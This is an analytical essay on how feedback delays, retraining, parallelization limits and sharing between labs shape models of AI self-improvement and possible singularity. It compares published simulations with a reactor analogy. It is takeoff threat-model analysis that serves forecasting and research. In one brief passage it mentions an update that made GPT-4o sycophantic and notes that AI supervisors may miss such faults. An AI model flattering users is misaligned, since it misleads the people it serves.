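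The levelling off in the fourth phase could come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, well below any limit on intelligence itself. So the second phase could end either because cycles can't get any shorter or because capability levels off first. Shorter training runs, which some simulations assume, would reduce the minimum cycle time but not eliminate it.

### Can fast loops get around the floor?

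Some research loops, such as a model rewriting its own harness, can take only seconds. Even a one-second minimum cycle time rules out infinite growth, but it would hardly constrain anything people care about.

Ord replies that the fast loops would soon run out of improvements. The harness is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. He expects a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own harness to make some gains and then stall, because the model itself isn't improving. This is a judgement, and he gives no measurements for it. Forethought reports large gains from improvements made after pretraining, which suggests that the fast loops may produce substantial gains before they stall.

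Li and colleagues warn that their proof doesn't cover a system that also has a channel of instant feedback. Suppose this channel has the same increasing returns as their original equation but a hundredth of its strength. By itself, it would produce infinite growth after about 139 years, compared with 16.65 months for the original equation, and the delayed improvements would make this happen sooner. So even a weak instant channel would restore the singularity in the model, provided its returns never run out.

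Ord's reply in effect denies that harness changes and other quick improvements would keep compounding on an unchanged model. Each new model might make a fresh set of harness improvements possible, which developers would find within days or weeks. Progress would then come in bursts after each training run, and the slow loop of training new models would still control the overall pace. If the quick improvements did keep compounding without a new model, the relevant minimum cycle time would be days or less, which would be a serious problem for Ord's view.

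### How much depends on ruling out infinity

Ord is clear that ruling out a singularity doesn't make self-improvement safe. If AI made progress ten times as fast, with no acceleration after that, the world would get a decade's worth of advances every year. In the example with a one-month floor, speed at month 60 is about 262,000 times its starting level, whereas doubling every 24 months would have increased it less than sixfold.

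According to a summary of his July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though he thinks recursive self-improvement "probably" won't ignite one.

The theorem is more useful for interpreting data. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability multiplies about 310 times in the first year but never becomes infinite. Someone who had only the standard model in mind might look at the first three months and conclude that a singularity was coming.

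Ord argues that no finite set of measurements can establish whether growth is singular without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law. Whether cycle lengths have a finite total depends on all the cycles still to come. In the chip example, the series with a one-month floor and the series with no floor are identical for the first 46.5 months, so somebody watching only computing speed could not tell them apart until a month and a half before the supposed singularity. Knowing how long it takes to make and install chips would help much more. This is one reason Ord wants AI companies to report their generation times.

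Some measures of capability can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, if a system's error rate falls to zero, the average time it runs before making a mistake becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at a particular kind of task. A single improvement could do this, and the theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every gain is finite. Ord sees a similar problem with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a skilled person. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system could still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas.

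Even detecting acceleration can take a long time. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the starting rate and exactly how much acceleration to look for. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine of them to distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth with a 5% error rate. In their illustrative model with no delay, that takes 17.3 months on average and leaves an average of 1.7 months before the singularity. If each improvement adds only 1%, the observer needs 130 of them but can tell after 6.6 months, about ten months before the singularity. Real observers work from papers, experiments and product launches, so they would probably need longer.

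## Simulations that add a retraining step

Training a new model takes months, but better algorithms could shorten that. If an algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, developers can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses this trade-off to estimate how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. He concludes that progress would still accelerate, but that the explosion would take 1.2 to 3 times as long as it would without retraining. He calls the paper a rough research note and isn't very confident in its methods.

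### Six doublings instead of five

Davidson measures acceleration by the number of times software has to double before software progress becomes twice as fast. Fewer doublings mean faster acceleration. Once AI does all the research, his median estimate is five doublings, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

That estimate leaves out training. To add it, he splits each research cycle into two steps, improving the software and then retraining the AI. The whole cycle takes half as long only if both steps do. Five software doublings halve the time the first step takes. The developer then uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half as much computation, so retraining also takes half as long. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

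Suppose the first software doubling takes a month. If it takes five doublings to double the pace, each one takes 13% less time than the one before, and software reaches infinity after 7.7 months. If it takes six, infinity comes after 9.2 months, about 19% later. Retraining matters much more when acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If the pace doubled with every software doubling, software would reach infinity after two months. Adding retraining means it takes two doublings instead of one, and infinity comes after 3.4 months. (These dates are calculations from Davidson's numbers.)

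He treats the two steps as strictly sequential, although developers can keep improving their software while a model trains. He also assumes that halving the computation halves the time, which depends on how well the chips can share the work. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if the chips can't share the work well enough.

### The spreadsheet model

Davidson's second method simulates a developer that has just spent 100 days training an AI that can do all AI research, and compares two versions of what happens next. In the version without retraining, every new algorithm immediately makes the AI more productive. He thinks this assumption is appropriate for better prompts and tools, and perhaps for fine-tuning. In the version with retraining, the developer uses half of its chips to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI. The AI's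 productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute, which weights each calculation by the efficiency of the algorithms used at the time.

For his central case, Davidson's description comes down to two equations. Let x be all the research done so far and T the effective training total, with both starting at 1 and time in days:

dx/dt = T / 60

dT/dt = x^1.5 / 200

Training makes the AI more productive, which speeds up research, and research makes the algorithms more efficient, which increases how much further training adds. The 200 is the number of days half the chips would need, at the original efficiency, to repeat the first training run, so better algorithms barely change the AI at first. In Davidson's table, T is 1.6 after 60 days, 2.5 after 100 days and 13 after 200.

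His text gives a hundredfold rise after 200 days, which looks like a mistake. The table shows a rise from 10²⁹ to 1.3 × 10³⁰ calculations, a factor of 13, and solving the equations also gives 13.

In the central case, software reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. Davidson also tried other rates of acceleration and a first training run of 30 days instead of 100. The last three columns show the months until software reaches infinity.

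| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Starting doubling time (months) | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | Not reported | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

(Davidson labels the 30-day cases differently, as the number of software doublings per doubling of research. The times without retraining match, so they seem to be the same cases.)

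If the first training run takes 100 days, Davidson thinks an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely, unless developers get large gains from running their models more efficiently or improving them after pretraining. He finds an explosion that fast much more plausible if training runs already take a month or less when AI takes over the research.

### Why the two methods disagree

The first method gives a delay of about 20% and the second a threefold slowdown, because they assume different training times at the point when AI takes over.

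At the start of the spreadsheet simulation, software doubles about once a month, which Davidson estimates is roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. Training still takes 100 days, which assumes the developer did nothing to shorten it while everything else sped up. In the first method, the developer shortens training whenever software progress speeds up. By the time progress is ten times as fast, a 100-day run takes about ten days, so it delays the later stages much less.

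The 30-day results support this explanation. In the central case, shortening the first run from 100 days to 30 reduces the slowdown from about threefold to twofold. Davidson therefore thinks the spreadsheet is the better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, and the first method if it does so gradually.

### Is the spreadsheet comparison fair?

As Davidson describes them, the two versions differ not only in retraining but also in how many of their chips they use for research, with one using all of them and the other only half. Without any delay, halving the research computing power would double the time to infinity, so some of the threefold slowdown would come from having less computing power rather than from waiting for a new model.

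However, the spreadsheets may not follow that description. Davidson also says that both versions start at a pace that would double software in 35 days if AI labour stayed constant, which is only possible if they start with the same amount of research. On that basis, the equations give about 4 months without retraining and 15 with it, close to his 5 and 16. If the version without retraining did twice as much research, it would reach infinity in only two months. So the slowdown probably does come from retraining, and the description of the chips is probably wrong.

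The rows of the table are harder to interpret because two things change between them. From the first row to the last, it takes fewer software doublings to double the pace, and the starting doubling time falls from 1.4 months to half a month. Starting nearly three times as fast would shorten the explosion even if acceleration stayed the same, so the drop from 27 months to 4.6 overstates the effect of stronger acceleration.

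The spreadsheet model also leaves out the wait for training to finish, during which researchers have to keep using the old AI. Instead, each day of training makes the AI slightly better that same day. Davidson mentions that the AI forecaster Ege Erdil built a version in which each new AI is trained from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

### How training time can shrink to nothing

Software reaches infinity in all of these simulations. Davidson's models have no minimum cycle time, so this doesn't contradict Ord's proof that software can't reach infinity when there is one.

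In the first method, each millionfold improvement in software makes training ten times shorter, and the remaining factor of 100,000 makes the AI more capable. A 100-day run falls to ten days after a millionfold improvement, to one day after a trillionfold improvement, and so on without end. Each cycle is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. The spreadsheet has no minimum delay either, because gains take effect as soon as the chips produce them.

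Even a fixed minimum training time might make little difference. If no training run could take less than a week, a developer starting from 100 days would reach that minimum after improving its software by a factor of about 8.5 million. Until then, the first method would work exactly as before. Forethought estimates that software could improve by a factor of between a million and 10¹⁶ after AI takes over the research, so software might stop improving before the minimum had any effect.

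The same check is useful for other models. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model feedback between research sectors, along with the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. At least one of the simulation's feedback loops must therefore be able to speed up without limit. The six-year figure could still be a fair guide to when growth becomes dramatic.

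### Retraining in takeoff forecasts

Davidson and Thomas Houlden apply the extra doubling to a fuller forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's stock of chips stays fixed. They run the simulation many times with different values for the initial speed-up, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of software.

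The main simulation has no separate retraining step, but a variant adds one. The table gives the probability, under each version, that AI makes several years' worth of progress, measured at recent rates, within a short period.

| Amount of progress | Period | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
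| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining makes almost no difference, and the small effect it has is in the opposite direction from the one expected. Some of this is probably noise, since the paper's main results differ by a percentage point from the "without retraining" column, even though both should come from the same model. But retraining can also make progress slow down more gradually. When software nears its limits and progress slows, the simulated developer can return to longer training runs and use the extra computation to get a more capable AI.

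The median returns also explain why the effect is so small. At those values, software has to double 20 times to double the pace of progress, so retraining only raises the number from 20 to 21. The five doublings in Davidson's earlier paper apply to a typical case in which progress accelerates. In roughly 40% of the simulations, progress doesn't accelerate at all after the initial speed-up.

Forethought says its estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time, but it's hard to see how. The estimate draws on surveys of researchers, thought experiments and a simple economic model, and the paper doesn't give a separate allowance for training in any of them. At the median, progress becomes eight times as fast and software doubles about every 11 days. If a training run still took three months, software would double eight times before the run finished. So training must already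 be much shorter by then, or most of the gains must come from changes that don't need a full run. The four-month figures depend even more on one of these being true, since four months is only long enough for one 100-day run.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a different simulation, which has three stages. AI first takes over a company's coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without human help. In this summary, the speed of these stages depends on the supply of computing power for experiments, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions. The summary doesn't mention a retraining delay in any stage, but it is short and the model is large, so the full version could include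 one.

If the full model has no such delay, the omission would mostly affect its fastest takeoffs. In the median case, better research taste alone isn't enough for acceleration, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so a wait of a few months would change little. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, and a fixed wait would take up a growing share of each cycle. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year. A missing delay would affect that estimate more than the 43% chance of getting there within three years.

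Lifland instead adjusts the two probabilities upward, to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. He accepts that these have longer lead times than software, but thinks a year might be enough for them to matter.

### Longer delays in chip design and production

Better algorithms can shorten a software company's training runs, but they don't make a chip factory produce chips faster. AI has to speed up hardware less directly, for example by finding better ways to build factories.

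Forethought's paper on the three types of intelligence explosion shows how much the lags vary within the chip industry. Factories can often start making a new design from a company like Nvidia immediately. Research at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, takes much longer to affect chip production, because ASML must first build the improved machines and factories must install them. Discoveries in basic materials science can take longer still. Putting the last parts into a new chip factory is also much quicker than making the machines that make its equipment.

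The slowest feedback loops may also be the strongest. Forethought puts the chance that AI-driven progress would accelerate at about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for chip technology, 80% for chip production and 90% for all three together. These are rough judgements that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Even if the software loop is weaker, it could produce most of the early gains because it repeats more often. Forethought expects this even if AI takes over chip and software research at the same time.

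In one of its scenarios, software and chip research are initially too weak to sustain acceleration. AI progress continues at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 while companies build factories, and eventually becomes extremely fast as robots produce more robots and chips. In another, a large software explosion comes first and produces technology that shortens the hardware delays, so chip production speeds up before software progress has noticeably slowed. Today's construction times are a reasonable guide to how long the first rounds of the hardware loop would take, but a much weaker guide to the later rounds.

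### Why more researchers may not help

A developer might try to make up for long cycles by using more AI researchers in each one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this works only up to a point. Although a second identical factory doubles output, two research teams that discover the same algorithm are hardly more useful than one. Extra researchers help only if they can do different work at the same time and combine the results.

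Most growth models already assume that extra researchers get in each other's way. In Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 23% faster. But every doubling has the same effect, however many researchers there already are. A million times as many would make progress about 63 times as fast, and with enough researchers there would be no limit to its speed. Trammell finds this implausible. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

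He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research an organisation can usefully do at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining research, such as software that lets AI agents work as a team. If the tools can keep 10,000 AI researchers usefully busy, adding another 10,000 achieves nothing until the tools improve.

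Whether research still explodes depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research, the usual result holds and the ceiling makes no difference.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply of research but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

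Trammell's ceiling is different from feedback delay. A developer that could put every improvement to use instantly would have no feedback delay, but it could still have a million AI researchers and useful work for only 10,000. It would need better ways to organise research. Another developer might be able to use any number of researchers but need six months to train each model. It could do a huge amount of research during those months, but all of it with the old model, so it would need faster training. A fixed minimum delay rules out infinite growth, whereas the ceiling does so only if it rises too slowly.

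The two limits overlap in experiments that have to happen in order. A training run is a series of many small updates to a model, each starting from the result of the last. More chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but Trammell argues that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Davidson's assumption about sharing the training work matters so much for the same reason. If developers can't keep shortening the sequence of steps, they can't keep using software gains to shorten training.

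Trammell's other bottleneck is coordination, where AI has some advantages over people. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so automation might raise the ceiling a lot in one go. But copies also tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr. Better AI can also speed up research without adding researchers, for example by choosing better experiments so that fewer are needed.

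A LessWrong post about Trammell's work, *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that coordination could largely stop being a problem if AI agents learned to exchange their internal states directly instead of writing to one another. Its author doesn't expect this soon, and some experiments would still have to be done in order.

Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem before they start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. His full paper, which the LessWrong post quotes, also suggests looking at the improvements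 people have already made to NanoGPT. If most of these improvements work without the others, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If most build on earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger team would not have saved much time.

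## Several organisations: a model of shared advances

The single-developer equation leaves out what a laboratory learns from its rivals. Burtsev extends the model by giving each organisation its own equation, in which a gain at one organisation also speeds up research at the others after a delay. In this version, a group of laboratories can amplify small gains even if the same gains would fade in each laboratory alone.

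### Gains within and between organisations

One reproduction number can't describe a group of laboratories, because a gain affects the laboratory that made it differently from the others. Burtsev therefore uses a matrix, K. Each entry is the rise in one laboratory's research productivity caused by a gain either at that laboratory or at one other, divided by the rate at which the benefiting laboratory's own progress gets harder.

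In this example, laboratories A and B are identical. A capability gain of 0.01 at either one makes further progress there 2% harder. It also makes that laboratory's own research 1.6% more productive and the other's 0.8% more productive. The table shows these productivity gains divided by the 2% increase in difficulty.

| Laboratory that benefits | Gain made at A | Gain made at B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
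| B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A laboratory on its own loses 2% to rising difficulty and gets 1.6% back, so a small gain fades. If both laboratories make the same gain, each gets 2.4% back, which is more than it loses.

The same thing happens if only A makes the discovery, but it takes longer to show. If A's head start is 1, it produces 0.8 at A and 0.4 at B one generation later. In the next generation, A gets 0.64 from its own gain and 0.16 from B's, for a total of 0.8 again, while B has 0.64. By the fourth generation, A has 1.05 and B has 1.02. Without B, A would have only 0.41 by then.

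The total across both laboratories rises by a factor of 1.2 each generation, from 1 to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and 2.07. This factor is the joint reproduction number. For a general table, it is the factor by which the group's gains multiply each generation once each laboratory's share of the gains is stable. Mathematicians call it the spectral radius of the matrix. Here it equals the sum of the internal and external values because the laboratories are identical.

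### Sharing has to go both ways

If the two laboratories share unequally, the joint reproduction number is

0.8 + √(b × c)

where b is what A gets from B and c is what B gets from A. With 0.4 in both directions this gives 1.2. If B still gets 0.4 from A but A gets only 0.1 from B, the result is exactly 1, so the pair is at the threshold. If A gets nothing from B, the result is 0.8, however much B learns from A.

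If a follower copies a leader without ever producing anything the leader can use, the follower benefits, perhaps a lot, but the pair doesn't become self-amplifying. The pair can amplify gains that neither laboratory could amplify alone only if some of the benefit returns to the leader.

With more laboratories, each link can be weaker. Five identical laboratories with internal values of 0.8 would reach the threshold if each got just 0.05 from each of the other four. The equation probably makes the threshold too easy to reach, because it adds the contributions as if they never overlapped. If three rivals find the same training trick, a laboratory benefits from it only once. A laboratory that is behind will also mostly discover things the leader already knows. The entries in the table should therefore count only what is new to the laboratory receiving it, which could be much less than what its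 rivals publish.

### Why delay leaves the joint threshold at 1

For small gains, Burtsev's network equation has the same form as the single-developer one, with a sum over laboratories:

dξᵢ/dt = −sᵢ × ξᵢ(t) + sᵢ × Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ × ξⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ)

Here ξᵢ is laboratory i's head start, sᵢ is the rate at which that head start would fade without feedback, and τᵢⱼ is the time a gain at laboratory j takes to help research at laboratory i. τᵢⱼ is the internal feedback delay when i and j are the same laboratory, and the transmission delay otherwise.

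Burtsev proves that gains fade when the joint reproduction number is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, but only for the case with no delay. This gap matters because transmission between organisations is the slowest part of the system.

Briat's theorem on constant delays, from the theory of positive systems, also covers systems with many interacting parts and several different delays. One of the equivalent conditions he gives for stability reduces, in Burtsev's equation, to a joint reproduction number below 1, which doesn't depend on the delays. Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson (2014), in *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays*, prove that stability is also independent of the delays in a wider class of systems, including some nonlinear ones, even when every link has its own changing delay. Their result would cover a laboratory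 that publishes one method after a month and withholds the next for two years.

The delays still affect the pace. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Exponential Stability of Homogeneous Positive Systems of Degree One With Time-Varying Delays* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2013), gives formulas for how much delays slow the decay of a disturbance in a stable system.

These theorems apply only if every entry in the table is zero or positive, meaning that one laboratory's gain never slows research at another. But a successful model might help a company hire its rival's best researchers or outbid the rival for chips. If that effect outweighed what the rival learned, the entry would be negative and the theorems would no longer apply. Delay could then affect whether the system is stable, as it does in a shower with a long pipe.

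### How transmission delay slows the pair

Suppose both laboratories use their own improvements after 0.3 years, while improvements from the other take T years to arrive. The long-run growth rate of a small gain then satisfies

growth rate = s × (0.8 × exp(−0.3 × growth rate) + 0.4 × exp(−T × growth rate) − 1)

The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, calculated from the model for a made-up pair of laboratories. Burtsev does not report these figures.

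| Value of s | T = 0.3 years | T = 1 year | T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 36 | 37 | 40 |
| 1 a year | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 a year | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

In the bottom row, making transmission ten times slower only about triples the doubling time, because two thirds of the feedback never leaves the laboratory. With s = 10, a generation lasts 0.1 years plus the average delay, which is two thirds of 0.3 years plus a third of T. A generation therefore lasts 0.4 years when T is 0.3 years and 1.3 years when T is 3 years.

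In the top row, each gain takes years to produce anything, so it makes little difference whether the results reach the other laboratory in four months or three years. Burtsev's simulations start near the top row and move down as research speeds up. Slow transmission would therefore hold back a takeoff much more once it was well under way than at its start.

The doubling times also apply only once growth has reached its long-run pattern. If A makes a discovery and T is three years, B gets no benefit for three years and A gets nothing back for six. Until then, A's head start changes as it would if B didn't exist, and with s = 10 it eventually halves about every 15 months. Somebody who watched A for five years would conclude that its gains fade, which is true of A alone but not of the two organisations together.

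### When a late advance is worth less

In the equation, an advance that arrives three years late helps just as much as one that arrives at once. This is implausible in a fast-moving field, because by the time the advance arrives, the second laboratory may have found something equivalent or switched to a design that the advance doesn't fit.

Suppose, for illustration, that an advance loses 30% of its value each year it takes to arrive. With a one-year transmission delay, the external value falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and the joint reproduction number falls from 1.2 to 1.08. With a three-year delay, the external value is 0.14 and the joint number is 0.94, so gains fade. The pair would stop amplifying gains if transmission took longer than about 23 months.

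This is consistent with the theorems, which hold the strength of every link fixed while the delay changes, but it makes them a weaker guide to policy than they first appear. Suppose a government tightens security at AI companies. If this only delays advances from reaching rivals, without reducing their value, the joint reproduction number stays at 1.2. If rivals get only half the value, the external value falls to 0.2 and the joint reproduction number falls to the threshold. Secrecy would probably both delay advances and reduce their value to rivals, but nobody has measured how quickly advances lose their value to the laboratories that copy them.

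### Fast and slow feedback in a nuclear reactor

A nuclear reactor also combines fast and slow feedback, and physicists understand it much better. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reproduction number is the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes.

Most of the new neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out almost immediately. *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary 136*, a page from a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives a prompt generation time of about 0.00005 seconds, which includes the time the neutron needs to slow down, meet another nucleus and split it. In uranium-235, about 0.65% of neutrons are delayed because they come from fragments of the split nucleus that have to decay first. Another page of the handbook, DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, gives an average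 delay of 12.5 seconds. The delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to about 0.08 seconds, more than a thousand times the prompt figure.

Suppose the reproduction number is 1.001. Prompt neutrons alone would give only 0.9945, so the reaction would die out without the delayed neutrons and can't grow faster than they arrive. Its power doubles roughly every 40 seconds, which gives operators time to react. If all the neutrons were prompt, the same reproduction number would multiply the power nearly 500 million times in one second. According to the handbook, reactors would then be impossible to control.

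Once the reproduction number passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction going by themselves, so the delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast it grows. At 1.01, power doubles about every hundredth of a second.

Sharing between laboratories works the same way. The next table gives doubling times, calculated from the model, for two pairs of laboratories, each with a joint reproduction number of 1.2 and s = 10 a year. Neither laboratory in the first pair can amplify gains alone, while both in the second pair can.

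| Transmission delay | Internal 0.8, external 0.4 | Internal 1.1, external 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 years | 4.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 years | 11.6 years | 2.7 years |
| No transmission | Gains fade | 2.9 years |

For the first pair, slower transmission can slow growth without limit, and cutting the link stops it. For the second pair, growth slows at most to a doubling every 2.9 years, because each laboratory's internal loop sustains itself. How much slow transmission could restrain AI progress therefore depends on whether any single laboratory's internal value has passed 1. The joint number is the same for both pairs, so it isn't enough to tell which case applies.

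Writers on AI risk have used the reactor comparison before. Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, argues that AI self-improvement stays governable only because certain delays slow it enough for human institutions to act, and that these delays are eroding. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, emphasises that the margin between a useful reactor and an explosion is narrow, at slightly more than half a percent.

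The narrow margin in a reactor, where only 0.65% of neutrons are delayed, doesn't apply to AI. In the first pair, a third of the feedback is slow. If every entry in that pair's table rose in the same proportion, the internal value would reach 1 when the joint number reached 1.5. The slow range would then run from 1 to 1.5, compared with 1 to 1.0065 in a reactor.

Crossing the margin would also be less dramatic than in a reactor. With a three-year transmission delay, the pair's doubling time is 2.2 years at a joint number of 1.4, 1.7 years at 1.5 and 1.4 years at 1.6. The doubling time doesn't jump suddenly because the slow loop takes only ten times as long as the fast one, whereas a delayed neutron generation takes about 250,000 times as long as a prompt one. A jump like the reactor's would need an internal loop that took minutes or hours and had a value above 1. Ord doubts that fast loops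 such as harness changes can keep compounding like this without a new model.

Pesce's point about control holds up better, but only in part. Delay gives institutions time, in AI as in a reactor. But reactor operators also have control rods, which set the reproduction number directly, and the number of neutrons in the reactor has little effect on the reproduction number in the short run. AI companies have no equivalent, and every gain in capability can change the reproduction number for the next one. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* also points out that the physicists who built the first reactor had worked out the role of delayed neutrons beforehand, whereas nobody has yet measured the strength of AI feedback.

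### Three ways to organise AI research

Burtsev simulates three networks of three organisations each, starting from his weak single-developer scenario. Effort is a multiplier on baseline research, where 1.0 is the level in that scenario.

In the network of closed laboratories, companies develop quickly and share little. The leader's internal value starts at exactly 1.00, and the other two are below 1. In the open ecosystem, all three are below 1, but strong sharing between them makes the group self-amplifying. In global competition, the organisations are rival blocs, each also below 1, and sharing between the two leading blocs raises the joint number to about 1.15. Burtsev gives this network extra effort because rivalry attracts resources, and a longer delay because advances take longer to move between blocs.

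| Network | Effort | Delay | First AGI | From first AGI to first ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 years | 6.13 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 years | 2.82 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 8.97 years | 4.45 years |

AGI arrives first under global competition, but ASI arrives almost a year sooner in the open ecosystem than under global competition, with a third less effort. Each date is for the first organisation to get there, so the dates don't show how far behind the others are.

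In the table, the network with the longest delay has neither the shortest nor the longest passage from AGI to ASI. The table can't show how much of any difference between networks is due to delay, because effort, sharing and the internal values also change from row to row. None of the runs Burtsev reports changes the delay alone.

Multiplying each network's times by its effort shows what would happen at normal effort, if effort multiplies research speed throughout. For example, 1.2 times the effort with a one-year delay would produce the same sequence of events as normal effort with a 1.2-year delay, only 1.2 times as fast.

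| Network at normal effort | Equivalent delay | First AGI | From first AGI to first ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.4 years | 7.8 years | 2.3 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 years | 10.8 years | 5.3 years |

(This adjustment is a calculation from the reported times, and doesn't appear in the paper.)

Global competition now reaches AGI last, so its early date in the original table comes from the extra effort. The open ecosystem is well ahead on both measures. This comparison still does not separate the strength of feedback from the delay. Global competition may be slower than the open ecosystem because its blocs share less, because sharing takes longer, or both.

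Delay can't be the main reason, at least at the start of the simulation. With Burtsev's starting values, s is about 0.1 a year in global competition. At a joint number of 1.15, a small gain would take about 46 years to double with no delay and 52 years with a one-year delay. By the transition from AGI to ASI, the slowdown from the delay could be substantial.

The global network also doesn't isolate the effect of slow transmission. The equation allows a separate delay for every link, but Burtsev describes each network with one characteristic delay. If that delay applies to every link, each bloc waits a year to benefit even from its own advances, compared with 0.3 years for the closed laboratories. A more realistic version would combine short delays within blocs with long delays between them, as in the two-laboratory example.

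The case that openness produces the fastest transition is therefore weaker than the table suggests. Burtsev chose how much the open organisations learn from each other, and he calls all the strategic parameters illustrative. With weaker sharing, the open network could have finished last. He has published the code, so anyone could rerun the global competition scenario with a delay of 0.3 years and everything else unchanged.

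## How long the cycle takes inside AI companies

Burtsev's half-year delay is only a plausible figure, and the 100-day training run in Davidson's spreadsheet comes from a rough estimate made in early 2025. AI companies know the real numbers, but in 2026 they published a good deal about how much work their models do and much less about how long each stage of the cycle takes.

### The stages after an idea works

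In March 2025, Forethought estimated that the training run for a leading model took about three months and that frontier releases came one to two years apart. Those figures are hard for outsiders to update because they need data on training compute to work out how long the runs last, and Cunningham and colleagues describe that data as scarce for models since 2024.

Companies can partly choose how long a training run takes. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, a company could retrain its March 2025 model a year later in one month instead of three on the same chips. If it also had 3.3 times as many chips, in line with the growth in the world's total, retraining would take about nine days. But training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so developers have mostly used their extra capacity to train bigger models.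 A company that wanted shorter cycles could probably have them by accepting a less capable model each time.

Post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining, has no fixed length. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, developers usually train many checkpoints (saved versions of the model) in small steps, sometimes merging them, to add new abilities gradually. A developer can release a checkpoint or keep training. The process is easy to get wrong, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. AI supervisors probably couldn't catch such faults, according to the article, and if they can't, people will have to keep checking by hand.

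Researchers at AI companies can use a new model before its public release. The charts in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, mark internal access to the model Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on its research teams about their work with the model. It published the model's system card (a report on its abilities and risks) in April, so the feedback had started before outsiders could read about the model.

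There is better evidence of time saved on integration. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two or three days. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system at Meta that cut the time needed to write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip, from weeks to hours. Meta uses these kernels for the models that choose advertisements. Those models don't write kernels, so the system speeds up integration without a model improving its own successor.

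### Why release dates are a poor guide

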